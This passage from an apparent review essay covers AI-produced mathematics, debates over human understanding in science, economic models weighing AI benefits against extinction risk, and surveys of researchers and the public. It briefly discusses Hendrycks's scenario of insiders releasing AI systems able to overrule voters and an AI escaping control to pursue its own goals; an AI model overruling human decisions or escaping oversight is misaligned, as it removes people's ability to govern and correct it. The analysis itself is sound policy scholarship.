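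The project tested five systems in October on ten new problems. The best was ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls an AI model many times. First Proof (2026) announced that it solved nine problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, the model it calls, solved seven by itself for $36. The organisers had changed both the problems and the scoring since the first round, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two rounds into a single success rate.

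The solutions were weaker in writing and attribution than in correctness. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's received negative average scores for exposition. In the earlier round, systems spelled out routine steps and glossed over the hardest ones. Several solutions to one problem borrowed wording, sometimes line by line, from an older paper by the mathematician who contributed the problem, and none cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a person who did this would have been accused of plagiarism.

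So AI systems now do well on Tao's first two goals and less well on the third. That gap may close, since citations improved between the rounds. The project doesn't test the invention of conjectures, definitions and frameworks because its organisers don't yet know how, though they consider it at least as important as proof.

All its problems also have known proofs of at most 12 pages. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 problems that were still open in August, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. Companies rarely announce failures, so the famous results show what AI can do at its best, not how often it succeeds.

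### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They granted that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but objected that companies harm mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark.

The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students could learn it. The signatories say that solving problems was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies that mass-produce answers may destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Hurried announcements also leave no time to explain the methods properly or credit earlier work. An idea from an AI system becomes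 part of mathematics only if people are willing to develop it, and the signatories fear that mathematicians will stop handing ideas down to one another. They expect other intellectual professions to face the same trouble.

Tao had come to this view recently. A few months earlier he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. In the week of the declaration, he wrote that companies were racing to build powerful, autonomous AI systems "regardless of their actual value to society".

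The declaration's signatories say that mathematicians, companies and society must deal with these issues urgently, but they make no specific proposals, such as asking a company to stop or change something. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, criticized this sharply in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics. But he thinks it naive to be surprised that corporations have commercial aims, and he observes that universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish. He argues that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. The criticism is fair, since the famous problems AI companies targeted are the kind of work mathematicians themselves had given prizes for.

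The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, contains 23 recommendations, such as disclosing the use of AI. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) wants universities to give new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of credit they have given new proofs.

Developers could similarly change their capability goal to AI that explains a proof well enough for people to use its ideas elsewhere. This would be harder to score than proving theorems. If developers scored it by asking readers how clear an explanation seemed, Goodhart's law would apply again, and they would get the slick prose that Tao warns about. A better test would be whether readers can solve new problems afterwards.

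### Nguyen and Gowers reply

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted in the same pair of responses that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof. They have accepted computer-assisted proofs, and they rely on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen sees a verified machine proof as one more tool, because experts already choose what to understand and take the rest on trust.

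He adds that a mathematical truth, like much else in nature, can be useful whether or not anyone understands it. If enough computing power solves a celebrated problem, people also learn that the problem didn't require exceptional human ingenuity. Finding a ship's longitude was once a great challenge with large rewards, and nobody regrets that satellite navigation has made the skill unnecessary.

Much of this is right. The bound on the primes shows that people can build on a theorem before they fully understand its proof, and Nguyen allows that mathematicians may later work together to interpret what AI produces. The comparison with navigation is weaker, because engineers understand how the satellites work and can repair the system. Even with the finite simple groups, some mathematician understood each part of the argument when it was written, whereas much of Alpöge's proof may not yet be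 understood by anyone.

Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, shares more of the signatories' worries but disputes their premise. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to those who solve problems in order to understand. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he didn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

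He is hard to dismiss as an industry spokesman. He has contacts at OpenAI and early access to some of its models, but the company has never paid him. His own research group had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and the success of language models has removed one of the main reasons for that work. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and fears that mathematicians will become bitterly divided over it.

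If Gowers is right, solving problems is not merely a proxy, and the declaration misdescribes what many mathematicians want. AI still might not give them what they want. If AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, it would greatly benefit mathematicians who want to know whether the hypothesis is true, but anyone who hoped to prove it would lose the chance to be first. Gowers's objection applies less to Tao's essay than to the declaration Tao signed, because the essay treats solving problems as one aim among several.

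Gowers also tells a story relevant to the signatories' concern for students. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began with the case of cubes, not knowing that Leonhard Euler had settled it two centuries earlier. He failed, but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and later understood that topic much better because he had found it himself. Students can therefore still learn from problems that a machine has solved, though whether they can build a career on such problems depends on what universities reward.

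### A test for when AI is better at science

The question is harder in medicine than in mathematics because lives depend on the answers. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) try to answer it for science as a whole. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of research, so that better models can't make their argument obsolete. They ask readers to imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly without giving reasons. They say people should use its answers, but nobody could explain why a vaccine worked or continue the research if the oracle were withdrawn.

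Their view is that one indispensable aim of science is lasting human understanding, shared across a community and serving human ends. They give three reasons:

- Understanding is valuable in itself.
- People need it to notice and correct failures, including the failures of AI systems.
- A society can't govern itself if it can't question the knowledge it acts on.

From this they derive a test with two parts, and researchers may delegate a task to AI only if it passes both.

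1. **Human understanding.** The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the results independently, and must keep the skills to do so in future.
2. **Human direction.** People who can be held to account must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

A result can be usable before anyone understands it. Heidari and Mohseni call such a result "verified" but not yet "understood", and they want researchers to state in their papers which of the two applies. Anyone who builds on a result that nobody understands should also say so. Funders should pay for research to explain such results, starting where a failure would be damaging or hard to reverse.

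Catching errors is a weaker reason for human understanding in mathematics than elsewhere, because proof checkers can confirm a result without anyone having to trust the AI that found it. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they mean, but they needn't follow the proof. The main reasons to understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be that understanding is valuable in itself and that it helps people keep the ability to do mathematics. Catching errors matters more in medicine, because a clinical trial is a much less complete check than a formal proof.

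### A drug that works for reasons nobody knows

Suppose an AI system designs a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and large trials show that it slows memory decline, but nobody can say how. The drug easily satisfies the human direction part of the test, because people chose the disease and can decide what benefit would justify the side effects. It fails the human understanding part for now, but patients could still receive it. The scientific record would list the drug as verified but not understood, and researchers would then give priority to explaining it.

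Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a full explanation of how they work, and they still lack one for lithium, which steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. But they know that the kidneys remove lithium from the blood, so they can predict that dehydration or certain painkillers may raise it to a poisonous level. This partial understanding prevents a good deal of harm, and researchers can often get it long before they know why a drug works.

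This example is also the core of Heidari and Mohseni's reply to the objection that their test leads to deaths by delaying cures. They say the test governs what counts as understood, not what people may use. They add that relying on things nobody understands has drawbacks of its own, and that humanity's survival may depend on being able to rebuild or replace the systems it relies on. In extreme urgency, they would even let AI do the research without people following it, but only with exceptional stakes, a democratic decision, disclosure, and priority for explaining the results afterwards.

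The reply works for a drug that already exists, but it is less convincing when researchers have to choose between explaining one drug and finding another. Suppose a team can spend the next year either explaining the Alzheimer's drug or finishing a second drug that would save 5,000 lives a year. If the team explains the first drug, 5,000 people will die because the second is delayed. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the first drug slowly harms patients and would kill 100,000 of them before doctors noticed, and that an explanation would reveal the harm in time. Explaining the drug would save an expected 1,000 lives, so the team would save more people by finishing the second drug. At a 5% chance the two choices are equal, and above that the explanation should come first.

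Heidari and Mohseni's priority for dangerous or irreversible failures fits this reasoning well. An explanation might also lead to better drugs, which would raise its value. But where the risk is low and nothing else depends on the answer, a year spent on understanding leads to 4,000 more deaths than it prevents. Heidari and Mohseni concede that money spent explaining results that already work can't go towards finding new ones, and say their three reasons justify the cost. They don't say how large a cost those reasons would justify, and the test gives a funder no way to work it out.

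The exception for urgent cases doesn't solve this problem. A disease that kills hundreds of thousands of people every year is a catastrophe for them and their families, but it is also normal, so it isn't clear that the stakes would count as exceptional. If they do, the exception covers much of medical research; otherwise, some patients will die because scientists wanted to understand their work, and those patients may reasonably ask who made that decision.

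## How to weigh large benefits against a risk of catastrophe

Very capable AI might bring enormous wealth and longer lives, and it might kill everyone. These outcomes are harder to compare than the effects of two drugs, where lives are at stake on both sides. Economists and philosophers have built models to make the comparison, and the highest risk worth taking ranges from a small fraction of 1% to 97%, depending on the model. A few assumptions explain most of the spread.

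### A year of growth against a year of life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that advanced AI makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate *g* but brings a yearly chance *d* that humanity dies out. To compare the two, he measures the value of a year of life, *v*, in years of consumption. A typical US figure for the value of a 40-year-old's life is $10 million, or $250,000 for each of perhaps 40 remaining years. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6.

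Running the AI for another year raises consumption by *g* in every later year. It also brings a chance *d* of losing all those years, each of which is worth *v*. Continuing is therefore worthwhile as long as

*g* > *d* × *v*

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the gain is 10% of a year's consumption. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of six years' consumption, the expected loss is 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption, so people should continue. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and they should stop at once.

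Even at a 1% risk they shouldn't continue for ever, because *v* rises as people get richer. Richer people have more to lose by dying, and another dollar does less for them. In this example they should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how fast the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists represent by γ.

When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, then *v* = 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when ln *c* = 4, which makes people about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. When γ is 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or 1.57. That takes only 4.5 years. The results agree with Jones's own table:

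| γ | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

The sharp drop occurs because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, while extinction would lower it to 0. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so under it any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth. Jones finds that unappealing, and many economists prefer values of γ above 1.

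### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model is more realistic about life without AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but introducing it carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
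| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In this model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra years of life aren't subject to the limit on the value of extra wealth, so people who care little about becoming richer would still accept a large risk to live twice as long. Amodei's forecast for medicine therefore matters more to the case for advanced AI than any forecast of economic growth.

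### How long to wait

Jones's models don't include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, but Bostrom (2026) adds it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without it, and about 170,000 people die each day.

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and gives them an average of 40 more years. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it with a chance *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97% risk, because this calculation compares launching now only with never launching, and people could instead launch later.

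The best delay depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom's formula gives these results when the risk starts at 50%:

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile only while the extra research would save at least about as many people as die of other causes during the wait. Intermediate rates of research progress justify the longest delays, because very slow research isn't worth waiting for and very fast research is soon finished.

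Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives another reason to pause late. Safety knowledge can go out of date as models advance, and knowledge from a late pause has less time to do so. But a late pause may mean going without earlier protection, or may come when the models are already too dangerous to study safely.

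Bostrom warns that pauses can backfire. Work may move to less careful developers, chips and algorithms may keep improving so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends, or a short pause may become a permanent ban. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who had objected to Anthropic's brief delays, calls such arguments for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom told critics in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, though he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible one.

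### The assumptions that separate the models

Counting future generations can reverse the result. Suppose the risk is 10% and a year's research would cut it to 9%. In Bostrom's basic model, people alive today do better by launching at once, because about 2.5% of them would die during the year. People not yet alive lose nothing by a year's delay, but they would never live if humanity died out. If there will be ten billion of them, with equally long lives, and they count as much as people alive today, waiting becomes the better choice. Ten billion is a low estimate if humanity survives for even a few centuries.

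Jones found that caring more about the future can also lead people to accept more risk. Suppose that the same number of people are born each year and that AI would double the length of every life. The population would eventually double, so someone who adds up the welfare of all generations, weighting each equally, would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. But this assumes that people must take the gamble now or give up longer lives forever. If they can wait, later generations can have the long lives with less risk.

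The value placed on life matters as much. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that society should tolerate almost no risk of extinction. They put the limit at 0.28%, with γ at 1.5, growth of 30% a year and future benefits discounted at 3% a year. (Their text misprints the limit as 0.0028%.) Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could live on $1 a year. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. Putting Jones's figure into their model raises the limit to about 16%.

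Small technical details can also change the answer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to cover pauses, but in August 2025 he reported an error in the code. In the corrected version, a pause was the better choice for some of the values he had tested. Such models are useful for identifying which assumptions matter, but a single number from one of them is not a sound basis for a launch decision.

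### Probabilities that nobody knows

Jones calculates that, with logarithmic utility, a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe justifies using the AI for 40 years, while a 2% risk justifies stopping immediately. He says both figures are "completely made up", and nobody has evidence good enough to distinguish them.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, objects that focusing on imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers distracts people from immediate harms and democratic questions. That is a danger when people present a guess as a precise number. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to allow or restrict the technology, and which policy makes sense depends on whether the risk is above some level.

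One way to use uncertain estimates is to calculate how high the risk would have to be to change the decision. With γ at 2, faster growth alone would justify a risk of up to 4.9%, and faster growth with longer lives would justify up to 29%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Both figures are above the first threshold and well below the second, so someone who accepts the survey must still decide whether AI will halve the death rate. The researchers have no special knowledge of that, and they may also be wrong about the risk.

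Spending money to lower the risk is easier to justify than a launch or a ban. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the same $10 million value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's US economic output per head. Jones assumes that at most half the risk can be removed, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of the risk. The best course is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

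Jones then ran ten million simulations with other values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best share of output to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, even with no weight on future generations, and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In another third it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The main weakness of these estimates is that nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk.

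### Keeping options open

Waiting has a value that an average risk doesn't capture, because a society can still launch after waiting but cannot undo a launch that wipes it out.

For example, suppose the future is worth 100 without the AI and 125 with it if all goes well. The system has either no risk or a 40% risk of killing everyone, and the two are equally likely. The average risk is 20%, so launching now is worth 0.8 × 125 = 100, the same as never launching. But if a year of testing would show which kind of system it is, people could launch it only if it was safe. The future would then be worth 125 half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 112.5. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay itself reduces that value by less than 12.5. If the tests would reveal nothing, waiting would only reduce the value.

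According to Jones, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have used economic theory to show that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are partly irreversible. This argument applies much more to systems that may be impossible to switch off than to tools their owners can withdraw.

Many people express the same concern through the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific proof is no reason to ignore a threat of serious or irreversible harm. In its strictest form, the principle bans anything that might cause such harm. That version is useless here because delay can also cause irreversible harm. Sick people can die in the meantime, and humanity might be left without a defence against some other catastrophe. A weaker version requires anyone who wants to take an irreversible step to show first that it is safe enough. This is close to Bengio's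 proposal for licences, and it leaves room to approve a system when the evidence improves.

### Who agreed to the gamble?

A patient normally chooses whether to have risky surgery, but a company that launches superintelligence would choose for eight billion people, who would not all make the same choice. Suppose that AI would add 20 years to every life if it went well and kill everyone immediately if it went badly. A person with 10 years left would gain life expectancy at any risk below 67%, because a one-third chance of living 30 more years averages out to 10. For someone with 60 years left, the limit is 25%. A launch with a 40% risk would therefore raise the first person's life expectancy and lower the second's.

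Bostrom acknowledges these conflicts. He argues that people who are old, sick or poor usually have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so anyone who gives priority to the worst off should favour a shorter delay. But his argument concerns their own interests, and they may care more about their grandchildren or humanity than about living longer themselves.

Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and chief executives will probably make the decision, and that their careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports a similar complaint from the researcher, Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026.

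Supporters of an early launch can reply that patients waiting for a cure didn't consent to the delay. Neither choice can have everyone's consent, so the disagreement is partly about whether imposing a danger on people is worse than failing to rescue them. Doctors treat it as worse, since a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to save five others with that person's organs. Governments do impose small risks on everyone, such as those from traffic and power stations, but under laws that voters can change. This is a reason to leave the decision about superintelligence to public institutions, even for people who expect those institutions to approve it.

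### Hendrycks and the utilitarians

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks objects to who is making the decisions. He argues that many influential people at AI companies are total utilitarians or lean that way, meaning they want to maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings, whatever the species. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than people from the same energy and materials, this theory would favour giving the AI systems nearly everything, even if humanity disappeared.

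Hendrycks fears what these employees would do if forced to choose between guaranteed human survival and a chance of a vast, happy population of machines, though he doesn't say they want human extinction. In a scenario he imagines, voters decide to keep people in control, but some employees think this blocks a better future and release AI systems able to overrule the voters. He calls this an "insider threat" and thinks the government may eventually have to block it. As an alternative to utilitarianism, he recommends "Eigenism", which gives more weight to the wellbeing of people to whom one is more closely connected.

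The best reply is that a total utilitarian has as much reason as anyone to fear a catastrophe from AI. A system that escaped control would pursue whatever goals its training happened to produce, and there is no reason to expect those goals to include anyone's happiness, even its own. The models also don't fit Hendrycks's description well. Bostrom reaches his 97% by counting only people alive today, whereas a total utilitarian would also count future generations and would usually wait longer. An unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute a moral theory either, since slave owners once found impartial concern for everyone's wellbeing unwelcome. Eigenism has awkward results of its own, because people can feel closely connected to their own nation or race.

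This reply doesn't cover the case that worries Hendrycks most, in which the machines really are happy and crowd people out. He offers little evidence that employees would act on such a view. His main figure is researcher Andrew Critch's personal estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. But his objection to a small group gambling with everyone's future applies whatever the group believes. Requiring outside approval for a dangerous launch would guard against utilitarians, reckless executives and honest mistakes. Officials wouldn't have to investigate anyone's moral views.

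### What the models say about which AI to build

Most of this work concerns when to launch a single, very general technology. Jones's second model can also help us choose between technologies. With γ at 2, an AI that halved the death rate and left economic growth at 2% would justify a 26% risk of extinction, while one that only raised growth to 10% would justify 4.9%. A capability goal that mainly raises output, such as automating office work, can therefore justify much less danger than one that would greatly lengthen lives.

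The risk worth taking also depends on what safer systems could do. Suppose a narrower medical AI carries no risk of extinction and leaves growth unchanged. A general AI would halve the death rate and raise growth to 10%. Jones's formula gives the largest risk that would be worth taking to have the general system instead:

| What the narrower AI does to the yearly death rate | Largest risk worth taking for the general AI |
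|---|---|
| Leaves it at 1% | 29% |
| Lowers it to 0.75% | 18% |
| Lowers it to 0.5% | 4% |

If the narrower system could deliver all the medical gains, the general one would add only wealth, and the tolerable risk from it would fall by more than four-fifths. This strengthens the case for differential technology development, at least where the safer system is feasible. If the narrower system had dangers of its own, such as helping someone design a virus, the tolerable risk from the general one would be higher.

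A narrower medical AI would also reduce the number of lives lost by waiting for superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, if treatments slowed age-related decline by 90% within five years, people could then postpone superintelligence for 50 years and lose fewer lives than they would in a 10-year wait today. He doubts that such treatments will arrive soon, because new medicines need long trials and then years to reach most of the world. The same delays would limit a general system in its early years, unless it could shorten the trials.

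We can't use the models to determine whether narrower systems can do so much, because that is a question about biology. Amodei thinks the large gains require an AI that can run the whole research process, which would put the choice in the table's first row. AlphaFold and rentosertib came from narrower tools, but neither has yet measurably lowered the death rate.

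## Who sets the goals and what reasons they give

AI researchers and company executives decide which abilities are worth building and which risks are worth taking. Researchers set most of the small goals, and executives set the large ones. Both need approval from people such as reviewers, investors or voters, so the reasons they give are good evidence of what those people reward.

### The reasons in highly cited papers

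In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined the reasons researchers gave one another. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities each presented as desirable, such as speed or novelty. They also graded each paper on how well it connected the project to a need in society and how fully it discussed possible harm.

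| What the paper contains | Need in society | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | 68% | 98% |
| A mention only | 17% | 1% |
| Some explanation or discussion | 11% | 1% |
| A rigorous argument or new insight | 4% | 0% |

Most authors appealed instead to qualities that other researchers value. They presented performance as a virtue in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working beyond the original data or task) in 89% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned justice or respect for persons. The share of papers with a company author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19.

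These figures are now dated, and they show what authors wrote, not why they did the work. A researcher who hopes to improve medical scans may leave hospitals out of a paper on image recognition because reviewers care about accuracy. But Birhane and colleagues chose conference papers partly because space is short, so what authors include shows what they expect their field to reward. A better general method may also serve many needs without its inventors naming one, as Kitano would argue. The authors' near-silence about harm is harder to excuse, because general methods have harmful uses too.

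*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using word lists to detect ten values. Performance, generalisability and novelty again stood out in AI subfields such as computer vision. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade, so researchers were apparently stating their reasons more often. It is unclear whether they thought more about society, because Jiang and colleagues don't report how many abstracts named a social need, and Birhane and colleagues had found that automatic labelling favours values that are easy to spot.

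NeurIPS began asking authors in 2020 to discuss the broader impact of their work. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes many of the resulting statements as vague and failing to mention bad consequences. The conference now has a checklist, reproduced in *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), that includes a question on whether the paper covers both positive and negative effects on society. Authors fill it in after the research is finished, which is too late to change that project's goal, though it may make them think harder about their next one.

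### What researchers answer in surveys

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. Of those who answered a question about goals, 77% put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, two-thirds of the participants were academics and about half were in North America.

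That wording made a large majority likely, because few people would admit to wanting an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, and even someone who wants AGI can ask for an acceptable one. Participants also chose which of 17 topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body, so the result on AGI may rest on far fewer than 475 people. It supports the modest conclusion that most researchers think the pursuit of AGI should depend on its risks and benefits. But 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. Most relevant here, 82% wanted public control of any AGI that a private company develops.

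Katja Grace and her colleagues have surveyed researchers about danger rather than goals. In 2023 they asked 2,778 researchers who had published at major conferences or in journals how likely AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2024 they asked 1,580 researchers the same question. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half of the 2024 group gave a probability of at least 10%, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

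O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to questions that treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty. In summer 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%), while only 3% named an existential risk.

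Both results can be true. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation, which is already happening, when asked for a single worry. Asking for a probability invites people to take extinction seriously, and people asked for only one worry can't report their second. Neither sample is necessarily typical, and only 7.6% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited started the questionnaire. Neither research team asked what AI research should aim for.

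### Company missions and public priorities

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues noted in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have the stated goal of building AGI. The reason these companies give is that everyone will benefit. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and Anthropic's founders gave it the legal purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

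Such a mission leaves open who will benefit and how much. The Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up in 2017, have the same problem. The first principle is that research should aim at "beneficial intelligence" rather than "undirected intelligence". Conn (2017) asked several experts about it in *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The philosopher Patrick Lin objected that "beneficial" means different things to different people and that it is rarely possible to benefit everybody. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering society IEEE, liked the word because it forces people to say whom they mean to benefit.

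Critics suspect that the real reasons are financial. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites the profit target in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft as an example of "straightforwardly commercial logic". Alexander argues that company leaders are sincere, at least when they warn of danger, because many of them gave the same warnings before they had companies. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity.

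Even sincere leaders may have to choose goals that bring in money. Alexander quotes a New Yorker article about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested that the company might avert an arms race by building a coalition of laboratories. He recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. A company needs investors to stay at the frontier, whatever its founders believe, so investors have a say in its goals.

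The American public has less influence and somewhat different priorities. In a late-September poll of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC research centre, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

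Other polls have found similar concern about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid advances meant to keep the country ahead of rivals like China.

These questions are mostly about pace, and someone who wants AI to develop more slowly may still want it to discover drugs. People can also call both innovation and human control very important without having to choose between them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, came closer to asking about a goal in October 2025. It reported that 64% of US adults opposed developing superhuman AI, either altogether or until someone proves it safe and controllable. A campaign group's poll calls for some caution, but the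 result is consistent with the AP-NORC figures.

The public and the companies disagree most clearly over China. Rivalry with China is one of the main reasons companies give for staying at the frontier, but it ranks lowest among the priorities that Ortutay and Sanders list. A company therefore can't assume public support when it cites China as a reason to hurry, though the low ranking doesn't make the argument wrong.

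### Polanyi's republic and Kitcher's citizens

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether the pursuit of AGI is "the kind of aim democracies should allow". Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the public should have any say in what scientists study.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wanted researchers to choose their own problems. In "The Republic of Science" (1962) he compared them to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. He argued that the helpers do best when they can all watch one another and add a piece whenever somebody else's move makes it fit. A manager directing everyone would waste most of what the helpers could see for themselves. Researchers likewise look at the latest results, work out what has become possible and choose the problem that best suits their skills, so published results coordinate them much as prices coordinate buyers and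 sellers. Each researcher can also judge work in a few neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgments maintain common standards without a central authority.

Polanyi thought that outsiders could damage science but couldn't steer it towards useful results, because nobody can foresee them. On a BBC programme in January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had to name a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb, which Polanyi counted as such a use, exploded that July. The story supports his point about foresight, but it also gives a reason to worry about leaving the uses of research undirected.

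The philosopher Philip Kitcher starts from the people whom science affects. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), he calls science "well-ordered" if its priorities match those that citizens would choose after an ideal discussion, which goes roughly as follows:

1. People who represent the full range of views in society say what they want from research.
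2. Experts explain what different lines of research might achieve, and how likely they are to succeed.
3. The participants revise their wishes in the light of this evidence and of one another's needs.
4. They agree on priorities or, if they can't, vote.

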